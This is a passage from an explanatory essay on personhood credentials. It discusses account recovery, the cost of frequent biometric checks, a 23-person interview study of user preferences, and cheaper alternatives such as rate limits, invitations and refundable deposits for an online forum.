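People often lose their phones, so recovery will affect many more users than deletion. Adler and colleagues suggest back-up codes, hardware tokens or security questions whose answers don't identify the user. Security questions were a poor way to reset passwords because users forgot the answers and other people could guess them, and using them for recovery would bring back both problems.

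Account recovery can fail in existing systems. Ide and Sharma (2025), in their review of identity apps, quote a complaint from a user of BrightID, a system based on social connections, that people could not get their accounts back if they had not set up "recovery connections". World's app asked users to connect Google Drive for a backup, a step that could confuse them and leave them without a backup.

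Frequent biometric checks limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but they also reject more honest people. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of honest users (an invented figure) and the errors are independent, the chance that an honest user is rejected at least once in *n* checks is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Time between checks | Honest users rejected at least once a year | Average time until a thief faces a check |
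|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 6 months |
| A month | 11% | 15 days |
| A week | 41% | 3.5 days |
| A day | 97% | 12 hours |

Monthly checks of 18 million users would wrongly reject users about 2.2 million times a year. Most people would rarely fail, but someone with worn fingerprints might fail nearly every time.

One of Oommen and Sharma's participants had to present documents and answer verification questions on every call and visit to the Social Security Administration, even after the agency had approved his case. Someone who needs a sighted helper may have to find that helper and reveal private information to them again for each check.

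Having an employee check people who fail the automated check would help them, but an attacker can use this option too. An employee who accepts a face and a document on a video call may be looking at a deepfake. An issuer could require people to recover their credentials in person, which is safer for those who live near an office but hardest on those who can't travel.

### What 23 people wanted from a credential

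In *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust*, Ide and Sharma also asked potential users what they would accept. In October 2024 they interviewed 23 people for about 90 minutes each. Most lived in the US, the UK or the EU. Participants watched a video about personhood credentials and discussed six uses: banking, healthcare, social media, AI chatbots, government services and employment checks. They then sketched designs and filled in a short survey.

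Most participants trusted governments to issue credentials, followed by non-profit organisations. A government ID was also the most popular basis for a credential, except for social media and chatbots. For chatbots, participants preferred a phone number, followed by an iris scan. Some accepted private companies as issuers for social media and chatbots. One participant did not want a government credential for social media because it would add another layer of surveillance.

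They disagreed about biometrics. Several thought a fingerprint or iris was less sensitive than a face, which cameras can recognise in the street. Another liked face recognition because it was quick. One woman who had heard of World ID said she would stay with email or traditional checks because she knew what information those kept.

The designs they asked for included:

- credentials that expire after 30 days, six months or a year, with reminders
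- a choice of evidence, depending on how sensitive the service is
- a video interview at enrolment, in which the applicant shows the room to prove that nobody is controlling them
- regular or random biometric checks to catch borrowed and stolen credentials
- limits on using a credential from an unfamiliar place or device

Some of these requests conflict with the privacy the same participants wanted. A limit based on location requires someone to check where Anna is. One participant proposed that several companies keep synchronised copies of users' documents so that each could notice misuse by another, but this would give a thief several places to steal them from. Participants also disagreed about whether there should be one issuer or many.

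The sample was small and unusually technical. About 65% of participants had a background in technology and 87% had a university degree, so it is weak evidence about people who struggle with phones. None of them tried a working credential. Four of the six uses normally require a person's identity, which may partly explain why government documents were so popular.

A November 2025 survey by DiResta and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, found a similar divide. Over three-quarters of respondents were willing to use credentials for banking or healthcare, but only about a quarter were willing to use them for social media. The forum would be asking for credentials in the kind of place where most people don't want to use them.

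### When something simpler would do

A service needs a personhood credential, or something like it, mainly when one person could do harm by being counted as many people. Other problems often have solutions with fewer drawbacks.

| Situation | Main risk | What may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a public website | Programs overload it | A limit on requests |
| Joining a small club's forum | Strangers and spammers get in | An invitation from a member |
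| Opening a free account | Spammers open thousands | A refundable deposit |
| A relative asks for money | The caller is an impostor | A call to a known number |
| Voting, or claiming one free item each | One person takes many shares | A credential |

A rate limit works best when it applies to something scarce. If a forum let each new account post twice a day, an operator with 10,000 accounts could still publish 20,000 posts a day. A limit on total posts by new accounts would stop this, but spam could then crowd out honest newcomers.

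A deposit makes each account cost something. Suppose the forum asks for a $1 deposit, which it keeps only if it bans the member, and it bans 90% of spam accounts and 1% of honest members (these figures are invented). A spammer with 10,000 accounts would lose about $9,000, whereas getting 10,000 CAPTCHAs solved costs $30. An honest member would lose one cent on average.

Buterin describes an early version at the Something Awful forum, which charged $10 for an account and kept the money if it banned the user. The hardest part of returning after a ban was getting another credit card, so the fee worked partly as an identity check. A price can also be too low to work, and Buterin says that Twitter's $8-a-month checkmark did not seriously limit abuse.

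Deposits also fail when the purpose is to treat people equally. A rich voter could pay for 1,000 accounts and outvote 900 people who each had one. It also doesn't make sense to require a deposit for a free service meant for people who can't pay. Buterin argues that an identity can act as a deposit for people without savings, because they lose something valuable if a service bans it.

The forum could combine these methods by letting anyone read, asking people who want to post for a small deposit or a member's invitation, and requiring a credential only when members vote on the rules. If Anna voted under a pseudonym used only for voting, the proof would not link her accounts. She could write about her illness under a second name and still have only one vote.
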